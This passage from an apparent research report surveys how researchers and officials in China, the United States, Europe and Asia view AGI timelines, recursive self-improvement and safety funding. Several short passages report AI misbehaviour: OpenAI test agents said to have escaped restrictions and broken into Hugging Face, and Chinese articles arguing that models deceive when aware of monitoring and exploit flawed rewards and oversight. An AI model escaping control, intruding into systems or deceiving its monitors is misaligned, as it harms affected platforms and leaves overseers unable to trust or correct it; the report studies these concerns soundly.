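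The clearest link between seeing progress towards AGI and thinking that it deserves attention comes from a survey conducted before ChatGPT's release. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) analysed answers from 327 specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. It found that 57% saw recent large models as significant steps towards AGI, and 58% thought that understanding AGI's possible development, benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field. The published figures imply that about 73% of those who saw such progress thought understanding AGI should be a priority, compared with about 36% of those who did not.

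Thirty-six percent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and those who agreed with the AGI statements were more likely to think so. Yet 23% of all respondents held this view and also expected NLP research to be good for the world overall.

### Differences between regions

The 2019 survey has the most useful regional results, although it groups people by where they took their first degree. Respondents rated how important it was, from 0 to 3, for companies and governments to keep AI safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. The average was 2.51 for people with first degrees from Asia, 2.23 for Europe and 2.18 for North America. It was 2.53 for China alone (23 people) and 2.19 for the United States alone (31 people). These samples are small, but they show no sign that researchers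 educated in China cared less about alignment. This is consistent with the later AI Impacts surveys, in which Asian-educated researchers gave a higher median chance of extinction or disempowerment.

Researchers educated in China were less familiar with safety research than those educated in the United States, averaging 1.98 compared with 2.48 on the scale from 0 to 4. But their views on how much more priority safety should have did not vary significantly with where they had studied or where they worked. The two groups may have been about equally concerned but had different chances to learn about the field through courses, colleagues or jobs. That would count against the idea that China does less safety work because its researchers are indifferent. However, most of the Asian-educated respondents worked outside Asia, and Zhang and colleagues had so few responses from people doing research in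 China that they excluded this group from one comparison.

Trust differed more clearly. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents educated in China rated their trust in Chinese technology companies to act in the public interest at 1.29 on average, compared with 0.46 among those educated in the United States. The Chinese-educated group also trusted Western companies more than the US-educated group did (1.56 versus 1.16). People who trust developers may see less need for independent safety organisations, even if they think alignment is important. Nobody has tested whether this affects their choice of work.

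Among language researchers surveyed in 2022, 61% of those in the United States thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, compared with 31% of those in Europe. People who believed this were also more likely to think that recent progress was leading towards AGI. Working in the United States may therefore be associated with greater confidence in language models, even though researchers who took their first degree in North America gave later forecasts in the forecasting surveys.

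This survey is nearly useless for China because only 3% of its respondents, about ten people, were there, while 58% were in the United States. Michael and colleagues found that opinions varied more within demographic groups than between them. The most closely related opinions predicted one another better than country or any other group membership predicted any answer.

### Students in Beijing

Direct evidence from inside China is scarce, so a survey of students carries more weight than it otherwise would. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) reports an April 2024 poll of 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. Corvino and Li recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each one 3 to 20 yuan.

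Half of the students agreed that AI will one day be more intelligent than humans, and 33% disagreed. Only 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed, so many of those who expected AI to surpass people must have thought it would not threaten them. In a ranking of possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

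Although 80% of respondents thought AI would do more good than harm, 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate it, and 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Fewer supported a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems (35% in favour, 43% against).

Corvino and Li suggest that China's weak funding for dedicated safety research at the time may have been partly due to optimism about safety. Their survey cannot be used to test this, and American opinion gives some reason to doubt it. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked American adults a nearly identical question about extinction, AI came last among the possible causes, as it had in China, even though the US has far more safety organisations. A YouGov poll, however, found more fear among Americans, with 44% saying it was at least somewhat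 likely that AI would cause human extinction.

Students are only a rough guide to researchers. The sample came from whole universities rather than AI departments, and many respondents will never work in the field. Greater knowledge may also change people's views. Students at Tsinghua reported more familiarity with AI than those at Peking University and were less likely to expect it to surpass humans. The comparisons with the United States are between students at two elite universities and American adults of all ages, who were often polled a year earlier.

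Students had to give their WeChat account names to be paid, so some may also have chosen answers they thought acceptable to the state. Corvino and Li think this was most likely to affect the questions on regulation and cooperation with the United States, where the popular answers matched government policy. The questions on extinction and superhuman intelligence were less sensitive, so students probably answered them more honestly.

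### From individual attitudes to national spending

Suppose the UCL pattern held in every country, so that existential risk or alignment was the main worry of 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of everyone else. A country with 10,000 AI researchers, 60% of whom thought AGI inevitable, would have 340 researchers with that worry. If only 40% thought so, it would have 260. The extra 80 researchers could matter in a small field, but only if someone paid them to work on safety.

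Ministers, research funders and company executives control most of the money for safety research, and these surveys did not sample them as a group. A correlation among researchers gives some indication of how many people might want to do safety work, but much less of how many posts a country will create. A government may fund safety research that few of its scientists asked for, or ignore a large number who did.

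The UCL figures combine people from 92 countries, so the link between belief and worry may not hold within each one. If researchers in one country were more likely both to call AGI inevitable and to want faster development, the combined figures would link the two attitudes even if no single country's did. Separate results for the United States and China would show whether the link holds within each. To connect belief with spending, a survey would also need to ask people when they expect AGI, whether they think research can make it safer, and what they are paid to work on.

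## Interviews and public statements: how researchers describe the road to AGI

Interviews and speeches provide some of the reasoning that survey forecasts leave out. A survey answer such as "a 50% chance of AGI by 2040" doesn't include what the respondent expects to happen on the way, what could cause delay or what might go wrong. Interviews and speeches cover far fewer people than surveys do, so they are more useful for learning why someone holds a belief than how common it is.

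*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports what 25 researchers said in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs (defined in the study as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), four had left such labs, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

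Twenty of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In the UCL survey, only 3.4% of respondents gave existential risk as their main worry. The two studies asked different questions and also recruited people differently. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, whom they found through searches for papers using phrases such as "recursive self-improvement", conference workshops on related subjects, and referrals and contacts from an alignment training programme. About one in seven accepted. Most of them had probably thought about the subject for years, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe.

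The interviews are more informative about researchers' reasons. Seventeen participants described much the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at writing code, then at machine-learning research, and finally runs whole research projects without people. In 18 interviews, participants feared that this would make every other danger from AI worse, and in 17 they feared that progress would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Six raised concerns about power concentrating in whichever company or country got there first.

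### Labs and universities

Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research by steadily improving existing methods. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, though the mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026 make that doubt harder to sustain. Only two of the 25 researchers clearly rejected the premise that AI could recursively improve itself.

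The exact numbers warrant some caution because Field chose the themes alone, and Claude, a model made by one of the frontier labs in the study, sorted the participants into categories for the charts. But the broad contrast between labs and universities doesn't depend on the charts, because participants described it themselves.

Lab researchers said that their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement, and that they had seen earlier objections to rapid progress fail one after another. Academics said that their profession rewards criticism and that its members remember decades of broken promises about AI. One PhD student said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a lab researcher thought academics feared losing their funding. The more sceptical participants replied that frontier labs answer to investors and have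 good reason to exaggerate. Some lab staff said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs, so part of the divide must come from people moving to where others agree with them.

Even if lab staff and academics each held these same views in every country, a country with more frontier-lab staff would seem to have a stronger national belief in self-improving AI. Surveys that mostly reach academics, as UCL's did, would miss much of that belief.

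### China, Germany and Britain

Field and colleagues discuss national differences briefly and call the discussion speculative because they had so little data. Participants who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo thought it impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented" and wanted to make money. Participants with European perspectives, especially from Germany and Britain, described similar doubts. One PhD student contrasted these doubts with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset".

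This is weak evidence about China because it consists of a few people's impressions of what others think, and the study's definition of a frontier lab excludes every Chinese company. The problem with the British evidence is that an interviewer could get opposite impressions of British opinion at Google DeepMind's London headquarters and at a nearby university.

The passage does not discuss France separately, and it gives no comparison with Japan, South Korea, India or any African country. The surveys described earlier are a better guide to those places, though still a limited one.

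### Two kinds of feedback loop

Chinese researchers have said much more in public. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Qian argues that many of them expect AI to improve itself, but by a different process from the one American labs describe.

American lab leaders describe a path to AGI through recursive self-improvement in software, with AI writing the code and running the experiments. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and that this could speed up the development of the next models. Sam Altman of OpenAI has set a target of 2028 for fully automated AI to build its own successor.

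Qian quotes Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Beijing company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), describing a longer loop. It starts with a multimodal model, which takes in images and sound as well as text. The system also needs a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will change when it acts. The system then acts in the physical world through a body with hands and feet, and uses the results as a training signal to modify its own model. Qian finds parts of this loop in the statements of many Chinese scientists and executives, but also finds several people who hold different views.

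| Person | Position | View |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo | Heads Tsinghua University's AI institute | AI must learn from people, then from virtual worlds, then from the physical world |
| Bowen Zhou | Heads the Shanghai AI Lab | Physical interaction is the last stage on the way to AGI |
| Song-Chun Zhu | Heads the Beijing Institute for General AI | AI should form its own values by interacting with people in the physical world |
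| Wu Yongming | Chief executive of Alibaba | Stored data alone cannot support self-improvement, because people have already said everything in it |
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner | Embodied AI is crucial, but large models will remain the foundation |
| Yan Junjie | Chief executive of MiniMax | AGI is multimodal by nature |
| Gong Ke | Heads a state-linked AI strategy institute | Bringing useful AI to everyone matters more for China than pursuing AGI |
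| Ren Zhengfei | Founder of Huawei | China should use AI for practical problems |

A loop that runs through robots is slower because a robot can't try something a million times overnight. 董, in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*, reports that Yao Maoqing, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot, told a Shanghai forum in July 2026 that real-world mistakes are expensive, feedback is slow, and one failure can wreck a machine. Yao estimated that the training data available for robots is less than one ten-thousandth of the amount used for leading language models, and that the industry might need 100 million hours of robot data before robots could follow open-ended instructions and do common tasks. Several speakers still expected robots to reach that point within two to five years. Many of these speakers build robots for a living, and the abilities they predicted are far short of AGI.

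Qian avoids presenting the embodied picture as a national doctrine. American companies build world models too, and Chinese companies disagree about what to build first. Qian also thinks chip shortages encouraged the Chinese picture, although Zhang Bo began working on embodied AI in the 1980s. The essay quotes prominent people but doesn't estimate how many Chinese researchers agree with them.

The embodied picture cannot explain why researchers educated in Asia give earlier dates for HLMI. Someone who thinks human-level intelligence needs a body and years of physical experience should expect it later than someone who thinks software will improve itself in a data centre. Either the embodied picture is less common among Asian-educated survey respondents, most of whom probably work outside Asia, or some other factor shifts their forecasts earlier by more than the embodied picture delays them.

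The two pictures could still lead to different safety work. If the decisive step happens in software, it may happen inside a company before the public hears of it. Half of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected labs to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and many participants wanted companies to report more about what they were doing. Someone who expects progress to come through robots has more time and warning, and the first dangers they see are those of machinery around people. Robot makers would need to deal with those dangers whatever they thought about AGI.

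Laboratories' public statements may not match what they do. According to Qian, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published a system in September 2025 that fed its own records of completed work back into training and discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement. Qian argues that automating programming is useful whatever one believes about AGI, so Chinese companies have little reason to announce it in Silicon Valley's terms.

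### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Z.ai and Tsinghua University held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing, where several of China's leading AI developers discussed what would come next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates about half of the transcript. The speakers did not share a view of AGI, and the embodied view was less prominent than Qian's account might suggest.

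Tang Jie, who founded Z.ai, predicted a major new method within the year and wanted models that could remember, keep learning and combine several kinds of sensory input. Tang expected AI to manage long tasks on phones and computers before it worked in the physical world. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, wanted AI to direct robots in laboratory experiments, since science still depends on slow physical tests. But Lin thought better memory would take at least another year and that developers see steady progress even when it feels sudden to users.

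Yao Shunyu, Tencent's principal AI researcher and formerly of OpenAI, came closest to the American view. Yao said Claude had already written 95% of the code for its own project and asked whether this wasn't a form of self-learning. Yao expected "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap", and one of the frontier-lab researchers described self-improvement to Field and colleagues in the same way.

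Asked about research culture, Yao said that Chinese researchers still preferred projects already shown to be possible and found it harder to commit to open questions such as continual learning. This preference might help explain why new areas of alignment research attract few people, though Yao did not mention alignment. Yao also thought that American labs might differ more from one another than Chinese labs do from American ones, which is a good reason not to treat either country's labs as a single group.

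At the summit, Moonshot AI founder Yang Zhilin argued forcefully against letting fear slow development. He quoted an exchange with the company's chatbot, Kimi, in which the reason to keep building AGI was that giving up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. Yang clearly accepts that some people are afraid of AGI, but concludes that developers should carry on.

In ChinaTalk's translation, only Zhang Bo discussed alignment. Zhang said that people want AI to take on harder tasks but also fear that it could surpass them and become a new kind of subject. Companies could leave the question of machine consciousness for later, Zhang said, but had to consider alignment and governance now. Zhang doubted that human values were a good enough standard, because people are greedy and deceptive and machines originally were not, and thought the most important thing to govern was the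 conduct of researchers and users. This concern about alignment leads to rules for people more than to technical research. Speakers may have said more about safety in the half that ChinaTalk cut.

### Liang Wenfeng's order of events

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, rarely speaks in public. In July 2026, a transcript of a meeting with potential investors spread across Chinese social media. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) explains that the 42-page document is presented as a machine transcription of a recording from 20 May, tidied up by AI, with speakers not separated and possible errors in names and numbers. The recording is not public. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) notes that DeepSeek did not officially confirm the document.

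There are still good reasons to trust the transcript's main points, though its exact figures and phrases are less certain. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek told the reporters 李 and 温 (2026) that the transcript was genuine, according to *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, their summary for China's *National Business Daily*. 姚 points out that Liang had already called AGI the company's destination in a 2024 interview.

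Liang described progress as a staircase. The 2025 step was reasoning written out before an answer, and the 2026 step was agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as it works, would come next. Liang thought this could lead to a singularity, where a model can do everything people can do and develops its own next version. Embodied AI would come last, doing housework and looking after the elderly.

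Liang reverses the order that Qian found among many Chinese scientists. Zhang Bo and Wu Yongming see physical experience as one of the things that make general intelligence possible, whereas Liang sees it as something that general intelligence makes possible. 凤凰网's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), another Chinese summary of the meeting, reports that Liang saw little connection between world models and the upper limit of intelligence. Liang also called multimodality a component rather than the main line, though Qian says DeepSeek had earlier counted it among three possible routes to AGI.

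Liang's view is therefore close to the one Qian attributes to American labs, except that Liang treats continual learning as central, while they treat automated coding as central. An investor asked when continual learning would arrive. According to the newspaper, Liang replied that the whole world was working on it and gave no date, so the transcript is better evidence that Liang expects self-improving AI than that Liang expects it soon.

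Liang's talk, as reported, is even weaker evidence of concern about safety. 李 and 温 condensed it into ten themes, including pricing, open-source release, chips and continual learning, none of which concerns the risks of a model that develops its own successor. A financial newspaper writing about an investor meeting might well leave such remarks out. But when Liang called "restraint" a core strategy, he meant giving up profit and side projects to improve the odds of building AGI, not building it more slowly.

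### The language changes in 2026

Later statements have softened the contrast that Qian's essay drew between American and Chinese views of the road to AGI. In September 2026, researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published the report "The Last AI Built by Humans". According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026), the report deals with how AI systems could refine their own abilities without people. Its subtitle uses the English phrase "Recursive Self-Improvement", which Qian had found missing from the work of the Shanghai institute and MiniMax.

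Two months later, Tang Jie went further than he had at the January summit. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*, reports that Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical route to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. Tang's comments show that a Chinese developer can both want AGI and worry about it, but they do not show how much Z.ai spends on reducing those risks.

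*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of an essay that Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, posted on a personal blog on 13 September. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI calculations run fast on chips, and expected AI to match or beat that work within six months to a year. Liu feared that a few companies would control the most advanced AI and leave everyone else with weak systems. Liu worried most about Anthropic, and compared its possible control of AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

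Liu's answer was to keep building. Liu argued that slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would develop the same models and end the same careers. Liu stayed at DeepSeek because it releases powerful AI openly and cheaply, which might keep power from concentrating. In terms of the four beliefs set out earlier, Liu seems to think that very capable AI is close and dangerous, but that the danger lies mainly in who owns it. Alignment research would not address that concern, because Liu fears an Anthropic model that does exactly what Anthropic intends.

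Irene Zhang, who wrote the ChinaTalk article, found mostly supportive comments in Chinese technology forums. Some people there dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings about AI as alarmism. She thinks Chinese technologists increasingly see American labs as motivated by hostility to China. If she is right, some researchers may reject arguments for safety work because of who makes them, even if they expect AGI soon. But online comments are a poor sample of researchers' views, and people who disagreed may have kept quiet.

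### Audience, censorship and money

All these speakers had reasons to choose their words carefully. Zhang Peng described Z.ai's feedback loop in an interview shortly before the company went public, when an ambitious goal had financial value. Qian says people in China often talk about AGI to position themselves commercially, match official language or stand out, and thinks the same mix of motives exists in the United States. Companies, universities and state laboratories all describe a similar loop, which makes pure marketing a less likely explanation, but they could also be repeating ideas they know officials like.

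Official framing is easiest to see in state media. In *From digital to embodied intelligence*, Lin and Chen (2026) interviewed Gong Ke for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, under an editor's note praising four initiatives by Xi Jinping. Gong's preference for spreading AI widely fits government policy. It may also be his own view, but an interview in that newspaper can't show whether it is.

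Censorship leaves fewer traces, because people usually don't say what they have left out. Liu was an exception, writing that AI might lead to communism by greatly raising living standards, then breaking off to say that the passage might not get past the censors otherwise. The rest of the essay, including its bleak view of AI and work, was still online five days later, and a state-owned outlet had covered it sympathetically. So a Chinese researcher can publish serious fears about advanced AI, at least when the criticism is aimed at American companies. Liu's essay doesn't show whether someone could say the same about a Chinese company or the government.

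Funding pressure can make people less candid as well as more boastful. Stanciuc (2026), in *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*, reports that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round after the leak of Liang's remarks about reliance on Nvidia chips and China's lag in AI. Other founders now have a clear reason to be less frank, even in private. Some participants in Field and colleagues' study described similar pressure at universities, including ridicule and lost funding. A startup founder in the same study said that labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year", which depends on managing what investors expect.

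Field and colleagues kept their interviews anonymous and let participants review their quotations before publication, so participants risked less by being honest. Anonymity does not correct for any bias caused by the absence of the 157 invited people who did not take part.

Statements that go against a speaker's interests carry more weight. When the moderator at AGI-Next asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in AI within three to five years, Lin called it "a dangerous question", because speakers at such events are not supposed to be discouraging, and then said 20%. At the same summit, Tang said that the gap with the United States might be widening despite the success of China's open models. Liang told investors that only a shortage of computing power stopped DeepSeek from building larger models, and that training one as big as the largest American models would take 50,000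 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. All three had something to gain from sounding more confident. No Chinese developer quoted here had a comparable reason to hide a large safety programme, so their silence about one is somewhat more informative than their enthusiasm for AGI.

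## Government documents: what states say they expect from AI

The officials who decide how much public money goes to safety mostly state their expectations in plans, laws, speeches and state-run newspapers. These sources differ in authority. Chinese ministries and provinces must act on a five-year plan, while a signed article in a Party newspaper may reflect only the views of its author and editors.

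### AGI in Chinese plans

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council also named risks to employment, privacy, law, social ethics and international norms. Qian thinks readers could safely take the Chinese term for AGI to mean general-purpose AI at that time.

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, China's Politburo (a committee of about two dozen senior Party leaders) called for attention to the development of AGI, an "innovation ecosystem" and the prevention of risks. According to ChinaTalk, this was the first time China's top leaders had used the term AGI.

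Since then the government has set firm targets for the use of AI but none for AGI. In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced the AI+ programme, which aims to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council called for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 went further on AGI. It encouraged work on multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and called on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian argues that in official use AGI can no longer mean just general-purpose AI, because the plan listed general-purpose large models separately. The wording suggests something beyond today's models, but not necessarily a machine that matches people at nearly everything. The plan gave no date for AGI, and its executive summary did not mention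 it.

Scientists may have influenced this passage. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed Xi Jinping and other Politburo members on AI. Qian counts Zheng among the scientists who think AGI must be able to act in the physical world. The plan also calls for developing general and industry-specific models in parallel, which resembles a 2024 proposal by Bowen Zhou of the Shanghai AI Lab. But shared wording can't show who influenced whom. Qian also found state-backed laboratories using the language of AI+ to justify AGI research they wanted to do.

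### Is China racing to AGI?

In ChinaTalk's early 2025 debate, a Believer argues that China is racing the United States to AGI, and a Skeptic disagrees. The table gives their main arguments about the Chinese government and its spending.

| Evidence | Believer | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | China's leaders committed themselves to AI years before ChatGPT | They wanted surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation, and spent only $300 million on a national AI "megaproject" |
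| 2023 Politburo statement | Everyone was discussing human-level AI, so the leaders must have discussed it too | The industry ministry then funded "AGI" alongside the metaverse, in projects planning data centres with just 1,024 AI chips |
| Local programmes | Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong announced AGI initiatives | The details emphasise health care, government services and transport |
| DeepSeek's success | Its founder met Li Qiang and Xi within weeks | Hardware companies got the best seats, and official support still focused on applications |
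| Chatbot licensing | A cautious government may still believe in AGI | Baidu waited months for permission to release its chatbot, which suggests that control mattered more than speed |
| Bank of China's AI programme | The bank promised $140 billion over five years | That is $28 billion a year for the whole industry, against $100 billion a year intended for the American Stargate project |

ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger than the Believer's, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, and no central project to build it. It thought the Believer's best argument was that DeepSeek had brought new investment and more attention from leaders. It also warned against treating China as a single actor, since some company founders were pursuing AGI while officials wanted practical results.

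The Skeptic's evidence on spending is weaker than it looks, because a government that believes in AGI can have less money to spend on it or may prefer a cheaper route. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), describes leading state-funded institutes exploring alternative routes to AGI, including embodied AI. A state that expected those routes to work would not need the huge chip clusters the Skeptic was looking for. Slow licensing is also ambiguous, because a government that believed AGI was near and dangerous would have good reason to hold products back.

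Some of the Believer's evidence is just as ambiguous. The Believer quoted a February 2025 *People's Daily* article in which Gao Wen described a transition from weak to strong AI. Gao had called AGI a distant possibility seven months earlier, so the article is poor evidence of a short timeline.

Later evidence has changed our understanding of what Chinese officials want more than of when they expect AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, argued in October 2025 that the Party-state had come to see general intelligence as attainable and necessary. It cited state-built computing centres and funding, as well as a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI was a certainty. That statement shows what a company wants investors to think, and is only indirect evidence of what officials believe. The Five-Year Plan is better evidence for the Believer, since in it the government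 itself set AGI apart as something to explore.

In an August 2026 article in the *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper, Z.ai founder Tang Jie described AGI as the commanding height of future industry. The newspaper's summary identified Tang by his posts at Tsinghua University. Tang asked for stronger state guidance and more support for high-risk research. The newspaper evidently considered the ambition acceptable, but Tang would have had less reason to ask for this help if the government were already providing it.

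ChinaTalk had said it would reconsider if the government or large investors began to centralise resources radically while changing their public tone. The tone has changed, but the plans and articles described here contain no national AGI project, deadline or concentration of chips. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". The Skeptic is probably still right that the Chinese state isn't racing, though it is now harder to argue that its leaders have no interest in AGI.

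### The warning in *Qiushi*

China's official press has also become more willing to discuss losing control of AI. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong Yan responded with *Who Takes the Blame if AI Goes Out of Control?* (2026), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theoretical journal. Zhong cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of losing control of AI and Yann LeCun's opposing view, and concluded that more and more people saw the risk as real. Zhong also blamed the accident on American policy, arguing that it left too much to the market.

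The journal itself went further on 16 November. In an article on the global governance of AI, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, but the article clearly warns of a threat to human survival on either reading.

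The warning takes up one sentence of a long article. Qing Yuan also discusses deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, autonomous weapons and the gap between rich and poor countries. Qing Yuan's proposals include tools for identifying risks, emergency response systems and firm limits that AI must not cross. But Qing Yuan wants countries to start with cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and does not suggest slowing AI development. The article strongly supports two of the four beliefs set out earlier, that very powerful AI is possible and that it could be catastrophic. It endorses research on safety technology more briefly and gives no date for the explosion.

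It isn't clear whether the article marks a change of policy. Qiushi's website repeated the passage on 27 November, so its editors seem comfortable with it. But in June a sister journal, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, had published an article by Yang Jianlei that described AI as a tool rather than a form of "digital life", and called fear of machines replacing people a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes. Researchers could reach different conclusions about what the Party believes depending on which article they read.

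Fan Yaolin (2026), who works at a research centre under China's industry ministry, made a more technical argument in *What Kind of AGI Do We Need?*, published in the *Guangming Daily* in November. Fan wrote that models may behave deceptively when they have information about their training or monitoring, and that models that learn to exploit flawed rewards can go on to exploit oversight itself. Fan argued that safety measures added from outside would therefore be unreliable, and concluded that society needs AGI only if people can observe, constrain and correct it. Many alignment researchers in the West reason similarly, though Fan thought both those chasing higher benchmark scores and those calling for a pause were asking the wrong question.

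### Other governments

Many governments have formally agreed that advanced AI could be dangerous. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories included China, the United States, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India, Canada and Singapore. Because governments with different policies all accepted this wording, it can't explain why their policies differ, and each government's own statements are more revealing.

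On 26 October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley Declaration, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that in the most extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He called this unlikely and said people need not lose sleep over it, but the warning was unusually direct for a head of government at the time.

**The European Union.** On 20 May 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but now expected it in 2026. This is the shortest timeline among the statements here. She was arguing for more flexible spending at a conference on the EU budget, and a rapidly changing technology was a convenient example. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that asks companies with the most advanced models to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks,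 harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

In March 2024, the French government's AI commission said it expected neither mass unemployment nor an automatic acceleration of economic growth from AI. It was more concerned that France would fall behind. The commission was an advisory body and did not speak for the government, and its forecast was about the economy rather than the limits of machine intelligence.

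On 28 May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law to promote AI. The law defines AI by its ability to substitute for human cognition, reasoning and judgement, but contains no prediction of how far that ability will go. It lists crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as risks.

**South Korea.** In May 2024 the government co-hosted an AI summit with Britain and signed a ministerial statement about systems that might evade human oversight, deceive people or copy themselves without permission. In a budget speech on 4 November 2025, President Lee Jae-myung said that a country one day late in the age of AI would fall a generation behind. Lee's warning is a reason for haste, while the risks in the ministerial statement are a reason for caution, though a government can consistently hold both views.

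**India.** At the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi acknowledged that some people worry about machines becoming more intelligent than humans, but said that only humans hold the key to their future. He described job losses as the most feared disruption and said that technology changes work rather than eliminating it. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 do list loss of control among the risks, but they favour innovation over restraint when other things are equal.

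These expectations have no simple relationship to the risks that governments emphasise. Britain gave its warning without a date, while the EU paired a very short timeline with detailed rules. South Korea acknowledged extreme risks but still called for speed. The statements come from different years, so some of the contrast may reflect how quickly AI advanced between 2023 and 2025.

### "Super intelligence" in Washington

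A new official term in the United States makes such comparisons even harder. According to the White House, Donald Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting in September 2026 to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies. The accord is little evidence of how capable officials expect AI to become, because companies could make such commitments whether they expected AGI in 2028 or never.

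Because "super intelligence" replaces "artificial intelligence", an American official who uses the new term may mean a chatbot or a system that reads X-rays. Counting the term in government documents would give the false impression that Washington had suddenly accepted the most ambitious forecasts. Qiushi still used the ordinary Chinese term for AI in its November articles, despite the agreement the White House had reported.

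Chinese official writing distinguishes AGI from superintelligence in its own way. In January 2026 the *People's Daily* published a dialogue between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. Peng treated superintelligence as a separate subject from AGI, which people discussed with enthusiasm. An official could therefore promote AGI as a useful technology and fear whatever comes after it. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously to specify which definition of AGI and which people in China they mean.

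### Beijing's reply to the calls for a slowdown

Events in September 2026 partly tested whether Chinese officials doubt the danger or the motives of those who warn about it. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay arguing for a global slowdown in AI development. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported his call. Amodei said that a slowdown would require cooperation with China, but he also called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

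*Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry replied to the essay two days later, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Relations were already tense because American security agencies had accused Chinese developers the week before of maliciously copying the abilities of American models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also denied China the most advanced computing power.

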